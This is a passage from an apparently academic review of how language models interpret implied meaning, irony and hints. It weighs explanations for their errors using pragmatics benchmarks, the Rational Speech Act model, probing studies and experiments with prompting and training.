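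The winning system, from a team called TeleAI, predicted the type of each answer and then looked up the class that type belongs to. To predict the type, it first separated the three types of non-reply from everything else, rechecked the uncertain non-replies, and sorted the remaining answers into the other six types. If it labels dodging as deflection, the type is wrong but the class is still right, because both types are ambivalent. This explains how the system could score 0.68 on the types and 0.89 on the classes.

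Thomas and colleagues compare these results with a baseline of 0.68 on both tasks, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained on the data. They conclude that systems have improved a lot on the classes and not at all on the types. But the baseline comes from the 2024 paper, which tested the model on different questions and accepted only one label per answer. The competition accepted any annotator's label, so the improvement on the classes is probably smaller than it looks, and performance on the types may have declined slightly.

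The most common mistake was confusing ambivalent answers with clear replies. This distinction was the main difficulty for the Duluth team's system, and human annotators also had trouble with it. The third-placed CSE-UOI system shows the trade-off between under-reading and over-reading. On 308 development examples, its first stage recognised 78% of the ambivalent answers and 84% of the clear replies, but more than a third of the answers it labelled as clear replies were something else. After its second stage, the system recognised 87% of the ambivalent answers but only 68% of the clear replies, so it missed fewer evasions and labelled more of the presidents' straight answers as evasive.

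## Surface wording or inferred intention: testing the explanations

When Huang and colleagues concluded that models rely on surface wording, they left open how. A model that misses the hint in "You must be tired" may never look past the words, or it may look and find nothing wrong with them. It may also recognise the hint and reply as if it hadn't, or know too little about how hosts talk. Each possibility gives an explanation:

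- literal default: the model takes an utterance at face value unless its form conventionally signals something else, as "Can you open the window?" does
- clash detection: the model switches to an implied meaning when the words don't fit the situation, without considering what the speaker knows or expects the listener to know
- unused inference: the model works out the intention, or has everything it needs to do so, but its answer depends on it too little, or it sets the wrong threshold for answering "ironic" or "a hint"
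- missing knowledge: the model would read the remark correctly if it knew some custom, expression or fact about the people

The table shows what a model with only one of these faults would do.

| Test | Literal default | Clash detection | Unused inference | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lie about a bad show | takes it as sincere | calls it ironic | describes the liar's aim if asked, may still call it ironic | recognises the lie |
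| A hint with nothing false in it | misses it | misses it | describes the hint if asked, may not act on it | misses it if the custom or the person is unfamiliar |
| The same hint, with the custom explained | still misses it | still misses it | may still not act on it | recognises it |
| The same hint, after a question about what the speaker wants | still misses it | still misses it | acts on it | still misses it |

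A missed hint is weak evidence for any one explanation because it is consistent with all four. Lies are better for telling the explanations apart, as are sincere remarks that a model reads too much into.

### Which wrong answers models choose

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu et al., 2023) examines which wrong answers models give, as well as how many. It covers seven kinds of question: polite lies, indirect requests, irony, breaches of Grice's maxims, metaphors, jokes, and whether two sentences belong together. In one item, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane answers that the latte here is unbelievable. The intended answer is that Jane doesn't want to discuss it. One wrong option takes her literally (she thinks it's the best latte in town), and another recombines words from the story (the man makes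 unbelievable lattes).

The researchers compared 374 people with seven models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's text-davinci-002. People mostly chose the intended meaning, occasionally the literal one and rarely anything else. Text-davinci-002 showed the same pattern but chose the literal option more often than people did. Medium-sized models chose the literal option most often, and the smallest ones guessed.

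Hu and colleagues also removed the stories and kept only the remarks and questions. For both models and people, accuracy fell most for irony and least for indirect requests and metaphors, so the models were using the stories. But when the researchers shuffled the words of each story, the best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphors. Perhaps a few telling words were enough, since the question and the answer options stayed in order. The researchers didn't test people on the shuffled stories, and people might also have answered some of the questions correctly.

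When newer models answer wrongly, they still tend to choose the literal reading. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) reused the same English items, adapted them to Chinese, and tested eight models with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Literal answers made up 79% of the errors in English and 66% in Chinese. They were the most common type of error in 31 of the 32 combinations of model, language and item type examined.

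These percentages mostly describe small models, because small models made most of the errors. With each task weighted equally, the four models with at most 10 billion parameters made about three quarters of the English errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 6 wrong answers out of 375, too few to say much about its tendencies. It may also have seen the items before, as they have been public for years.

Cao and colleagues also wrote new questions about dialogue from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese *My Own Swordsman*, and gave them to ten native speakers of each language. The table shows the percentage of errors that were literal. I calculated the last column from the readers' accuracy on the 20 items of each kind.

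| Items | Models | People | Number of errors by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes, English | 37.5 | 20.6 | 68 |
| Irony, English | 54.3 | 44.8 | 30 |
| Maxims, English | 65.2 | 59.5 | 42 |
| Jokes, Chinese | 29.6 | 11.9 | 67 |
| Irony, Chinese | 75.6 | 15.0 | 20 |
| Maxims, Chinese | 35.9 | 16.7 | 18 |

The researchers conclude that models are more prone to literal readings than people. The gap is large enough to support this for jokes and Chinese irony. For English irony and maxims, the gap is only 6 to 10 points and could easily be chance, because it rests on just 30 or 42 human errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than the native speakers in five of the six rows.

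Choosing a literal answer also doesn't show that a model reads literally by default. As Cao and colleagues point out, the literal option usually repeats words from the remark, which may be enough to make it attractive. When a prompt asked models to consider the speaker's state of mind, a smaller share of their errors were literal but a larger share were other wrong interpretations, so avoiding the literal meaning didn't always lead them to the intended one.

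Missing knowledge produces literal errors too. *VakyArth*, a test of Indian languages, found that 59% of the models' wrong answers to four-option questions were literal, compared with the 33% expected if errors were random. Many involve fixed expressions. A Tamil mother who tells departing guests to wet their hands and go is inviting them to stay for a meal. Three models concluded that the guests should go home and eat, and two that she was giving hygiene advice. One of those two, Sarvam-105B, was specially trained in Indian languages. A Punjabi parent who promises to bathe in the Ganges once the daughter is married is expressing relief at a duty fulfilled, but all the models predicted a trip. A person who had never heard these expressions would probably make similar mistakes, even if they were good at reading intentions.

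PILAPS supports the same explanation less directly. Models from Chinese developers scored 67% in English and 71% in Chinese, while models from English-speaking developers scored 66% in English and 56% in Chinese. The models from English-speaking developers may lack knowledge of Chinese conventions, or they may be worse at Chinese in general.

### A listener who reasons about a speaker

A precise account of inference helps to show how far a language model falls short of it. The Rational Speech Act model, which the Wavelength experiment used to give clues, provides one by expressing Grice's reasoning as a calculation. Its standard example is "some", which literally allows for "all" but usually suggests "not all". Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger.

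Suppose a host who had three guests says on the phone, "Some of them have left." One, two or three may have left, each with probability 1/3, and she could have said "all" instead.

1. A literal listener only rules out what is false. "Some" is true in all three cases, so each keeps its probability of 1/3. "All" would leave only the case where three have left.
2. A speaker chooses words for that listener, preferring those that make the truth more probable to him. If one or two guests have left, "all" is false, so she says "some". If all three have left, "all" gives the truth a probability of 1 and "some" only 1/3, so she says "some" with probability $\frac{1/3}{1/3+1} = \frac{1}{4}$.
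3. A pragmatic listener reasons about that speaker. He asks how likely she was to say "some" in each case, and the answers are 1, 1 and 1/4.

| | One has left | Two have left | All three have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener after "some" | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Speaker's chance of saying "some" | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Pragmatic listener after "some" | 44% | 44% | 11% |

In general, for a meaning $m$ and an utterance $u$,

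$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto [u \text{ is true of } m]\,P(m), \qquad S_1(u \mid m) \propto L_0(m \mid u)^{\alpha}, \qquad L_1(m \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid m)\,P(m).$$

$P(m)$ is how likely the listener thought $m$ was before hearing anything, and $\alpha$ is how strictly the speaker prefers the more informative words. The table uses $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = 4$, the probability that all three have left falls from 11% to 0.6%.

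The result also depends on what the listener knows and what the conversation is about. If the guests came in one car, he may start out 90% sure that all three have left, with 5% each for one and two. The same steps then lower "all three" only to 81%. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (Cho and Kim, 2024) describes the standard contrast between questions, in which "some" clearly suggests "not all" in answer to "Did all the students pass?" but not in answer to "Did any students pass?" If the host only wants to convey whether anyone has left, "some" and "all" work equally well when all three have gone. Starting from equal probabilities again, "all three" then ends up at 20% instead of 11%.

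Step 2 also needs a list of what else the speaker could have said, and the model doesn't include one. If the host could also have said "only some" with no extra effort, the probability that all three have left rises to 24%, because she would have used that clearer phrase if one or two had left. Grice's derivation also lacks such a list, as the case of "several" showed.

Each explanation of the models' errors corresponds to a fault in this procedure. A model with a literal default stops after step 1. A model that detects clashes notices that the literal meaning has a low $P(m)$ and reverses that meaning, skipping step 2. A model with missing knowledge has the wrong $P(m)$ or the wrong list of things a speaker might say. A model with unused inference has the parts but doesn't combine them.

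The basic version can't produce exaggeration or irony, because its literal listener rules out every meaning that would make the words false. One extension has the listener also consider what the speaker wanted to convey. If a friend says that her kettle cost $10,000, she may only have wanted to show that the price annoyed her, so the listener infers an annoying but ordinary price. Another extension, *(RSA)^2* (2025), has the listener infer the speaker's rhetorical strategy. It predicted people's readings of "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard about as well as the earlier extension did, but it handled exaggerated prices less well.

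### How closely language models follow it

Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, compared Llama-3-8B with the Rational Speech Act speaker in step 2. Their example is a room with a small red desk, a small yellow desk and a large red chair. "The red one" should mean the desk, because someone who meant the chair would have said "the chair". They used 2,940 such games, each with seven pieces of furniture, and compared the probabilities the two models assigned to each possible description.

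Llama's ranking of descriptions correlated with the Rational Speech Act model's at up to 0.74, but their probabilities correlated at only 0.30. Llama could tell true descriptions from false ones, but it preferred complete, literal descriptions to shorter ones that were sufficient. Jian and Siddharth see no clear evidence that Llama is a good pragmatic speaker. The mismatch may partly be a fault in the Rational Speech Act model, since people often give more detail than a listener needs and the study did not test human speakers. However, the prompt had told Llama to use as few words as possible.

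A study of prices may help explain where the difference comes from. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro what a kettle, a watch or a laptop had probably cost, given what the buyer said. The models mostly took the stated price too literally. They also treated round numbers as exact and non-round ones as approximate, whereas people hear "$50" as roughly $50 and "$48" as exactly $48.

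The models' interpretations correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53. But their estimates of what the items usually cost correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, and their estimates of the price at which a buyer would find them expensive at 0.78 to 0.97. When the researchers fed each model's own estimates into the Rational Speech Act model, the output correlated with human interpretations at over 0.9. So the models had the knowledge they needed but didn't combine it to interpret what was said.

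That is the clearest case of unused inference in the literature, but the researchers fitted two parameters of the Rational Speech Act model to the human answers, which gave it an advantage over the language models' direct answers. The language models are also small or from 2024. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) provides similar evidence from an error analysis of GPT-4o. One group of errors, mostly on breaches of Grice's maxims, disappeared with every prompt that stated a pragmatic theory. A paragraph of theory adds no information about the people in a story, so the model must already have had the information it needed.

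Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, made language models carry out explicit Gricean steps. In one item, Betsy is asked how Alex's performance was and answers "Alex sang a song", which suggests that the performance was dull. A language model proposed four interpretations and judged which maxims the reply broke, and a fixed procedure used the results to choose among the answer options. This roughly doubled the odds of the intended answer compared with asking the same model directly, and the choices were also closer to those of human participants.

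Most of that gain came from generating possible interpretations first, not from Grice's maxims. When the researchers replaced the maxims with irrelevant sentences that kept the key words, such as a statement that the answer is relevant to building a house, the odds still rose by a factor of about 1.7. Leaving the maxims out altogether worked just as well. Generating interpretations first helped GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B but not GPT-4o. When GPT-3.5 and people judged which maxims a reply broke, people were more reluctant than GPT-3.5 to say that one had been broken.

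If language models worked like the Rational Speech Act model, those that speak well should also listen well, because the listener in step 3 uses a model of the speaker. But models are often better at one than the other. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, most of the evidence is that models judge better than they speak, but in one task GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 spoke perfectly and judged 14 and 18 points worse. Some gaps in this study are just formatting failures, though. In one case Claude followed the judging instructions only 5% of the time.

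### Why "some" is a poor test

Scalar implicature is useful for testing because the correct inference is well understood. But a model can learn "some means not all" as a fact about vocabulary, much as it learns that "passed away" means "died", so a correct answer doesn't show that it inferred the speaker's intention.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested this with 271 implicatures, 46 of them from the word "some". In a typical "some" item, the utterance is "Some places nail them for tax" and the implied belief is that not all places do. Models had to say whether the belief was true. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got all 46 right even when the researchers had removed the utterance, so their perfect scores on these items aren't evidence that they inferred the belief from what was said.

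The older experiments have a similar weakness. Cho and Kim found that BERT and GPT-2, two small models from 2018 and 2019, represented "some" sentences as more similar to "not all" versions than to "possibly all" versions (170 of 198 sentences for BERT, 145 for GPT-2). Only GPT-2 was affected by whether the preceding question contained "all" or "any", and only slightly. They relate these results to two theories of how people understand "some". In one, "some" implies "not all" by default and context can cancel it, while in the other, the listener infers "not all" only where the context calls for it. But the similarity may only mean that "some" and "not all" occur in similar texts.

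Testing scales other than "some" and "all" is more informative, because people infer "not hot" from "warm" much less reliably than "not all" from "some". A model that interprets words as people do should show the same variation. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six small models on 60 such pairs, both by comparing how probable the model found each continuation and by asking it directly. The variation appeared only in some combinations of model and prompt. The two methods agreed weakly, with correlations mostly between 0.10 and 0.25. The Qwen models looked extremely literal by one method and almost perfectly pragmatic by the other, so the choice of method can change whether a model appears to understand implicature. Text probabilities are an odd measure here, because "The movie is good" may be followed by "The movie is excellent" more often than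 by "The movie is not excellent" for reasons unrelated to implicature.

In the study by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, implicatures in natural conversation were much harder to recognise than those of "some". For example, a speaker in a telephone transcript says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family plays golf near home. People recognised 78% of 50 such implicatures. The best large model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%, and the others, including GPT-5.4, recognised fewer than 50%.

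A score below half on these true-or-false questions may not mean that a model can't recognise the belief, because "true" was always the right answer and a model that answers "false" when unsure will score below chance. The researchers judged people more leniently, counting a belief as recognised when its rating was above the raters' own average. Another of their measures needs no threshold. It checks whether the belief becomes less likely, as it should, when the speaker continues "Unfortunately the house is taking up time". The best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, lowered the belief's probability in 84% of cases, against 92% for people, a difference of four items. So some models seem to follow the direction of the evidence fairly well but draw the line between true and false in a different place from people.

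### What internal states can establish

Researchers can look for an inferred intention inside a model instead of relying on its answers. Kwon did this with the probe for whether a sender wanted appreciation or criticism. Several other results from that study are relevant to what such a probe proves.

The probe worked equally well (99%) on versions of Qwen and Llama that had only learned to predict text, before any training to follow instructions. So models pick up information about what a writer wants just by learning to predict text. A model processes text in successive layers, and in the smallest Qwen model the probe was perfect at layer 24, but changing the activations there did nothing. Changing them began to have an effect at layer 28. This fits the idea that the model represents the wish and then fails to pass it on, although Kwon notes that the same delay occurs with many features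 that models do use.

The intervention is harder to interpret because it pushed every reply towards appreciation, including replies to people who had asked for blunt criticism. In two Qwen models, the share of those people who got feedback fell from about 80% to about 10%. Kwon argues that the intervention does more than turn feedback off, since the direction he used has little in common with the one that separates replies with and without feedback. That may be right, but a model that praises everyone isn't making better use of what it inferred. A more convincing experiment would strengthen whichever wish the model had represented, appreciation for some senders and criticism for others, and check whether both groups got better replies.

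Kwon also tested whether a probe could tell if a user wanted support or help with a problem. The probe was right 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 57% for predictions from the words alone. In this case, though, changing the activations in random directions had as much effect as changing them in the learned direction. The activations contained the information, but there is no evidence that it affects replies.

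Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B to separate rhetorical questions from real ones, using one collection of posts from Twitter and one from Reddit. A probe trained on one collection still worked on the other, scoring 0.7 to 0.8 where guessing gives 0.5. This alone doesn't show that either model has a single internal signal for "this question isn't asking for an answer".

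But probes from the two collections picked out different questions as the most rhetorical. Their overlap, measured as shared examples divided by all examples that either probe picked, was often below 0.2. With an overlap below 0.2, two probes that each pick 100 questions share at most 33. Some probes responded to a stance that the writer had built up over a whole argument, others to the grammar of a single question. Both count as detecting rhetorical questions, but only responding to the writer's stance sounds much like understanding what the writer is doing.

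Probes can therefore refute the claim that a model has no information about a speaker's intention, but they can't show that the model got this information by reasoning about the speaker. Without an intervention, they also can't show that the model uses the information. Outside researchers can't probe closed models such as GPT-5, so none of this evidence covers the strongest systems.

### Errors in both directions

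A literal default can't explain over-reading, which is common. The 2025 models called most of the opera singers' lies ironic, and Arai and Ren describe models that see ill will in an offer of help. All five models in VakyArth mistook an elder's "You look quite thin" for mockery, though it is a conventional expression of care in Punjabi. Kim and colleagues also found some over-interpretation in READI. Models with only a literal default would have taken the lies as sincere and the offer at face value.

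Clash detection explains the opera stories well, but it explains little about the groceries or the word "thin", because nothing in those situations contradicts the words. It also doesn't explain how models ever recognise "The air feels stuffy" as a request, since the air may well be stuffy. It is probably a good description of how models judge irony in short stories, but not of how they read in general.

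Missing knowledge is the best explanation for the errors with the Tamil and Punjabi expressions. It also fits the elder's remark, which shows that ignorance can cause over-reading. But it doesn't explain errors by models that demonstrably have the knowledge. The models in the price study knew what kettles cost, those in CAPRI could name the user's country and still chose the wrong units, and models that followed taarof in Persian didn't in English. Knowledge can also make a model look better than it is, as the renamed characters in ZhenhuanBench showed.

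Unused inference, including a badly set threshold, explains the most results. It allows for models both missing hidden meanings and seeing ones that aren't there, and it predicts that the type of error will change with the question. GPT-5.4 tended to miss coded posts among ordinary ones, while GPT-4o was too ready to call a marked phrase a euphemism. The comparison is imperfect because the models and tasks differ, but a fixed preference for literal or hidden meanings would be hard to reconcile with results like these across the field.

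This flexibility is also the explanation's weakness, because a researcher can explain any error after the fact by saying that the threshold was too high or too low. The explanation is testable only when the researcher measures the inference separately, as the price study did. For small models, a literal default remains plausible, because they choose literal options far more often than chance in two languages, and there is less evidence that they have inferred a better reading.

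### Is a cue different from an inference?

One could object that the contrast between surface cues and inference is confused, because people also infer intentions from cues. The guest who understands "You must be tired" relies on the hour, a yawn and the wording, and a model that relied on enough such cues, in the right combinations, would be doing the same. Using surface cues and inferring an intention would then differ only in degree, with no sharp boundary between them.

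Hu and colleagues consider a version of this. Their models had no built-in representation of anyone's mental state, yet they often chose the intended meaning. The models may have relied on statistical regularities in language, in which case people may sometimes do the same. Or learning to predict text, which is full of people's beliefs and wishes, may have given the models a rough theory of mind. The study couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Kwon's finding that text prediction alone produces information about a sender's wish makes the second explanation more plausible, but doesn't show that models use that information as a theory of mind.

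I think the objection is right that there is no sharp line, but we can still measure a difference of degree by checking which changes affect the answer. A reader who infers the speaker's intention should change his answer when the words stay the same but a fact about the speaker's knowledge or aims changes, and keep it when only the wording changes. A reader who relies on a narrower set of cues will pass many tests but fail when those cues don't match the speaker's intention. Knowing where his method will fail matters more than whether we call it inference.

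People also made mistakes by this measure, calling some of the non-ironic opera remarks ironic. But when the singer was lying, they adjusted their answers much more than the models did.

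## From reading to reply: written reasoning, prompts and training

A guest can understand that "You must be tired" is a hint to leave and still answer badly, for example by saying "I see, you want me to leave", which states openly what the host avoided saying. Most tests so far measure only whether a model understands a remark. SI-Bench, which is built on private Chinese chats, also measures how well it replies. On that test, the best models explained the other person's motives better than a human expert did, but the expert wrote better replies.

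Researchers have tried to improve one step or the other by making models write out their reasoning, adding advice to the prompt, and training models further.

### Analysing before replying

Huang and colleagues had each model answer 312 SI-Bench dialogues twice, once with a prompt that asked only for a reply and once with a prompt that asked for a five-part analysis first. Three annotators scored both replies without knowing which was which, and had to choose the one they preferred when the scores were equal. The table shows the average scores out of 10 and how often the reply written after the analysis won.

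| Who replied | Score after analysis | Score without analysis | Pairs won after analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.07 | 5.37 | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.94 | 37.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 5.32 | 5.28 | 37.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 4.85 | 4.47 | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.07 | 4.54 | 48.6% |
| Average of all eight models | 5.04 | 5.09 | 36.7% |
| Human expert | 6.13 | 6.40 | 43.4% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the analysis consistently makes replies worse. The win rates support this, but the scores barely do, as the analysis lowered them by an average of only 0.05 points out of 10. Three models scored higher after the analysis, yet those replies still lost most comparisons with the direct ones. This is possible because the scale has only three values (0, 5 and 10), so ties must be common, and annotators may have favoured the direct reply when the scores were equal. The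 analysis seems to have made replies less appealing without making many more of them bad.

Some of the "direct" replies in the comparison probably involved reasoning too, because models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro reason by default before they answer.

The researchers examined cases where the analysis and the direct reply both earned 10 points but the reply written after the analysis earned 0. In the one they describe, the other person is pressing for a call. The model analysed the situation well and chose the strategy "shift the topic", but its reply carried this out literally by changing the subject. The direct reply also steered away from the call, but by turning the talk towards keeping each other company. In an invented example, if a woman writes "So are you calling me or not?", the literal change of topic "Have you eaten yet?" would ignore her request. "Stay and chat with me a bit" would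 also avoid the call, but it would respond to her wish for attention.

The prompt probably contributed to this. It gives the model a list of techniques that includes changing the subject, and requires the reply to match the chosen technique. Yet the scoring guide gives 0 to a reply that stalls the conversation by evading or diverting the topic, so a model can follow the prompt and still score 0. Huang and colleagues don't report how many such cases they found, so the example doesn't show how common this failure is.

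They also removed one part of the analysis at a time for four models, reportedly using 100 dialogues per model. Leaving out the strategy lowered reply scores for all four. Leaving out the other person's motivation raised Doubao 1.5 Pro's score from 4.32 to 5.91, which makes sense because its analyses of motivation were mostly wrong. But these averages seem to come from far fewer than 100 dialogues. After rounding, 22 of the 24 published averages are multiples of 5/22, as expected from 22 scores of 0, 5 or 10 but not from 100 such scores. Nearly all the differences between averages are smaller than 1.8 points, and differences that small could easily be chance if single scores vary by about 3 points.

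The human expert also did slightly worse after writing out the analysis, with a win rate of 43.4% over 312 pairs. That is a little over two standard errors below half, so the effect is probably real, but it comes from one person. Huang and colleagues suggest that the fixed steps interfered with the expert's intuition and made the replies stiff.

### Where an extra step helps

Written reasoning helped models a lot on CAPRI, the test of whether they choose the right unit for a user's country. Miao and colleagues found that the models' default reasoning raised the share of correct units, and that prompting them to work out the user's background before answering raised it further. With that prompt, the share of correct units matched or exceeded the share of conversations in which the models could name the country. It can exceed that share because a model that mistakes a French user for a Brazilian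 will still correctly answer in Celsius.

With the instruction, the models more often linked the country to the unit explicitly in their reasoning. Larger models sometimes made this connection without being told to. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models still had a clear gap after the instruction, so telling a model to make the connection doesn't ensure that it can.

Kang and colleagues tested each model on the same ZhenhuanBench questions about veiled insults from a Chinese palace drama, changing only how much the model reasoned. Results differed by model. The table shows overall scores in percent.

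| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium or high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 61.1 | 65.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.4 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.6 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 52.1 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 10 points, with a margin of error of less than 3, and went from trailing Qwen3.8-Max to leading it by 6 points. None of the changes for Qwen3.8-Max was distinguishable from zero. The smaller Qwen model gained 3 points from a little reasoning and lost most of that gain with more reasoning.

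In other studies, reasoning made little difference. DRInQ tests whether models understand what a question such as "Don't you feel cold?" implies in a given scene. When Arai and Ren had twelve models write an explanation before choosing an answer, average accuracy on the hard items rose by about 0.2 points. GPT-5 Mini gained 6 points, but its score also varied by 5 or 6 points between runs. In *Are they lovers or friends?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) had nine models infer the relationship between two speakers in film dialogue. Reasoning models and chain-of-thought prompts helped very little and sometimes amplified social biases.

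### A rule for when to reason first

These results fit together better if we treat the written reading as a step that can succeed or fail. Let $q$ be the chance that the reading is right, $g$ the chance of a good answer based on a right reading, $b$ the chance of a good answer based on a wrong one, and $d$ the chance of a good answer without any written reading. Reasoning first is better when

$$q\,g + (1-q)\,b > d.$$

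In CAPRI, $q$ is close to 1 once the conversation contains two cues, and $g$ is also high because the country determines the unit. With invented but plausible values of $q = 0.98$, $g = 0.95$ and $b = 0.6$, a model that reasons before answering succeeds 94% of the time, against perhaps 70% for one that answers directly. The models had both pieces of knowledge but did not combine them, a fault the previous section called unused inference.

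A private chat is different, because a correct reading doesn't determine the reply. Thousands of sentences would count as shifting the topic, and most of them are clumsy. If $q = 0.8$, $g = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, reasoning first succeeds 44% of the time, so a model that gets half of its direct replies right does better without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best analyses in SI-Bench and still lost more than 60% of its pairs, so its $g$ was probably low. For Doubao 1.5 Pro, $q$ was low as well.

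ZhenhuanBench mostly uses multiple-choice questions, so a model that reads a line correctly can pick the right option, and reasoning matters mainly if it improves the reading. The insult about the quick pregnancy takes several steps to work out, so reasoning can help a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro. Qwen3.8-Max may have had less to work out, because it seemed to know the show. When Kang and colleagues renamed the characters, it lost almost 10 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost under 4. A model that has memorized what viewers said about a line gains nothing by working it out again. Testing both models on the renamed scenes with maximum reasoning would check this explanation, but the researchers ran those scenes only with reasoning switched off.

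DRInQ shows that a definite answer isn't enough for written reasoning to help. Its questions are multiple choice too, and the models' typical mistake was to read too much into a detail, such as a confident tone. A model can write an explanation for a harsh reading as easily as for a kind one, in which case $q$ doesn't change.

### Advice in the prompt

Arai and Ren wrote four sets of instructions for DRInQ, aimed at the errors they had seen:

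- be conservative, and don't choose a reading merely because the context allows it
- be charitable, and don't assume hostility without evidence
- reason like a cooperative listener, from the question to the context to the speaker's intention
- do all of these together

GPT-5 Nano rose from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 Mini from 71% to 81%, while the larger models hardly changed. Asking the model to reason like a listener helped most. The gains stopped at roughly GPT-4o's score of 82%.

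GPT-5 Nano's starting score of 41% is suspiciously low, because the same model got 45% on the 400 hardest items with an ordinary prompt. If the 41% refers to all 819 items, the model got only about 37% of the easier ones right, which makes no sense unless something else was wrong, such as a weaker prompt. Some of the 32-point gain may therefore come from fixing a poor baseline. The researchers also wrote the instructions after studying errors on the same benchmark, so we don't know how well those instructions would work on other questions.

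Advice to be charitable suits DRInQ, where models infer ill will too often. It would probably lower scores on ZhenhuanBench, where a speaker's feelings match her words in only about a quarter of the items. Such advice may do little to improve a model's ability to tell friendly remarks from hostile ones, and mostly change which answer it gives when unsure. In signal detection theory, this would mean shifting the response bias $c$ and leaving the sensitivity $d'$ unchanged. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the same advice on a test with equal numbers of hostile and friendly remarks.

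Kang and colleagues found that models did worse on 216 multiple-choice questions when the prompt included a textbook definition of mock politeness. The definition describes an attack in polite form that listeners usually understand but can't expose on the spot.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With definition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on the benchmark | 59.3 | 43.5 |
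| Gemma-4-31B | 65.7 | 61.1 |

Kang and colleagues note that a definition had helped in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, which asked models to label 100 Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite. A definition of mock politeness helps with that task because it explains one of the labels. But most ZhenhuanBench questions ask what a speaker meant or what a listener concluded. For those, the remark that listeners usually understand may mislead models, because many scenes depend on a listener taking the insult for a compliment. If this is the reason for the losses, they should be largest on questions about listeners, but Kang and colleagues don't break them down that way.

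### Training

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis and colleagues, 2023) compared how well different kinds of training teach models to recognise implicature, as when someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the answer "I wore gloves" means no. Models trained only to predict text did little better than chance, and so did those trained further on dialogue or on instructions written once for a whole task. Models trained on instructions written for each individual example did much better. These models are now old, but the result explains why later researchers looked for detailed examples and not just more text.

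Kang and colleagues took this a long way with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They started from 338 of the drama analyst's readings and trained in several stages:

1. They rewrote each reading as a fixed sequence of evidence, mismatch between feeling and words, what each listener understood, the speaker's intention, and the answer. The model learned to reproduce these sequences.
2. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A correct answer earned 1 point, a correct mismatch label 0.3, and the listeners up to 0.3 in proportion to how many the model got right. A badly formatted answer lost half a point.
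3. They then had the model answer each training question 16 times, to find questions that it got wrong but could nearly answer.
4. The model studied the analyst's readings for those questions again, with two or four times the usual weight, and the researchers repeated the cycle.

Stage 3 needs a correction for luck. On a question with four options, a model that guesses blindly will be right at least once in 16 tries with probability

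$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{16} \approx 0.99,$$

so one success proves nothing. The researchers subtracted the guessing rate from the share of correct tries. If the model was right in 7 tries out of 16, it exceeded the 25% expected from guessing by about 19 points, so the question counted as nearly within reach. Without this correction, the model appeared able to gain 31.4 points from more practice, and with it, only 4.2.

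On the public multiple-choice questions, the model's score rose from 36.8% to 52.3% after stage 1, to 55.7% after a round of reinforcement learning, and to 67.0% after the full cycles. Its final score was higher than GPT-5's (53.3%) and about the same as that of Kimi-K2.6 (66.8%), a much larger model, but well below Gemini 3.7 Flash's (79.0%).

After stage 1 with the full readings, the model scored 62.0% on the 216 held-out questions, a gain of 25.5 points. It still scored 56.9% when the researchers replaced the analyst's reasoning in the training data with placeholders but kept the format and, apparently, the correct answers. So most of the gain came from practising the questions and the format, and the analyst's reasoning added about 5 points. That reasoning was still better training material than Kimi-K2.6's. When trained on only the 253 questions that Kimi could solve, the model scored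 55.6% on the held-out questions with the analyst's readings and 49.5% with Kimi's reasoning.

The improvement also depended on the format of the prompt and the answer. The final model answered 74.5% of the held-out multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt had the same format as in training, but only 59.3% with an ordinary prompt. When it had to describe in its own words how each listener reacts, it barely improved, from 26.9% to 27.4%.

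Little of the gain carried over to other tests. The table shows scores on those tests before and after training on ZhenhuanBench, without any training on the tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Implied meanings, Chinese | 65.8 | 66.3 |
| Implied meanings, English | 65.6 | 67.1 |
| Sarcasm in Chinese posts | 42.8 | 47.7 |
| The same posts without their topic | 45.9 | 51.9 |
| Sarcasm in English texts | 28.1 | 31.4 |
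| Choosing the sarcastic one of two English texts | 82.0 | 86.0 |

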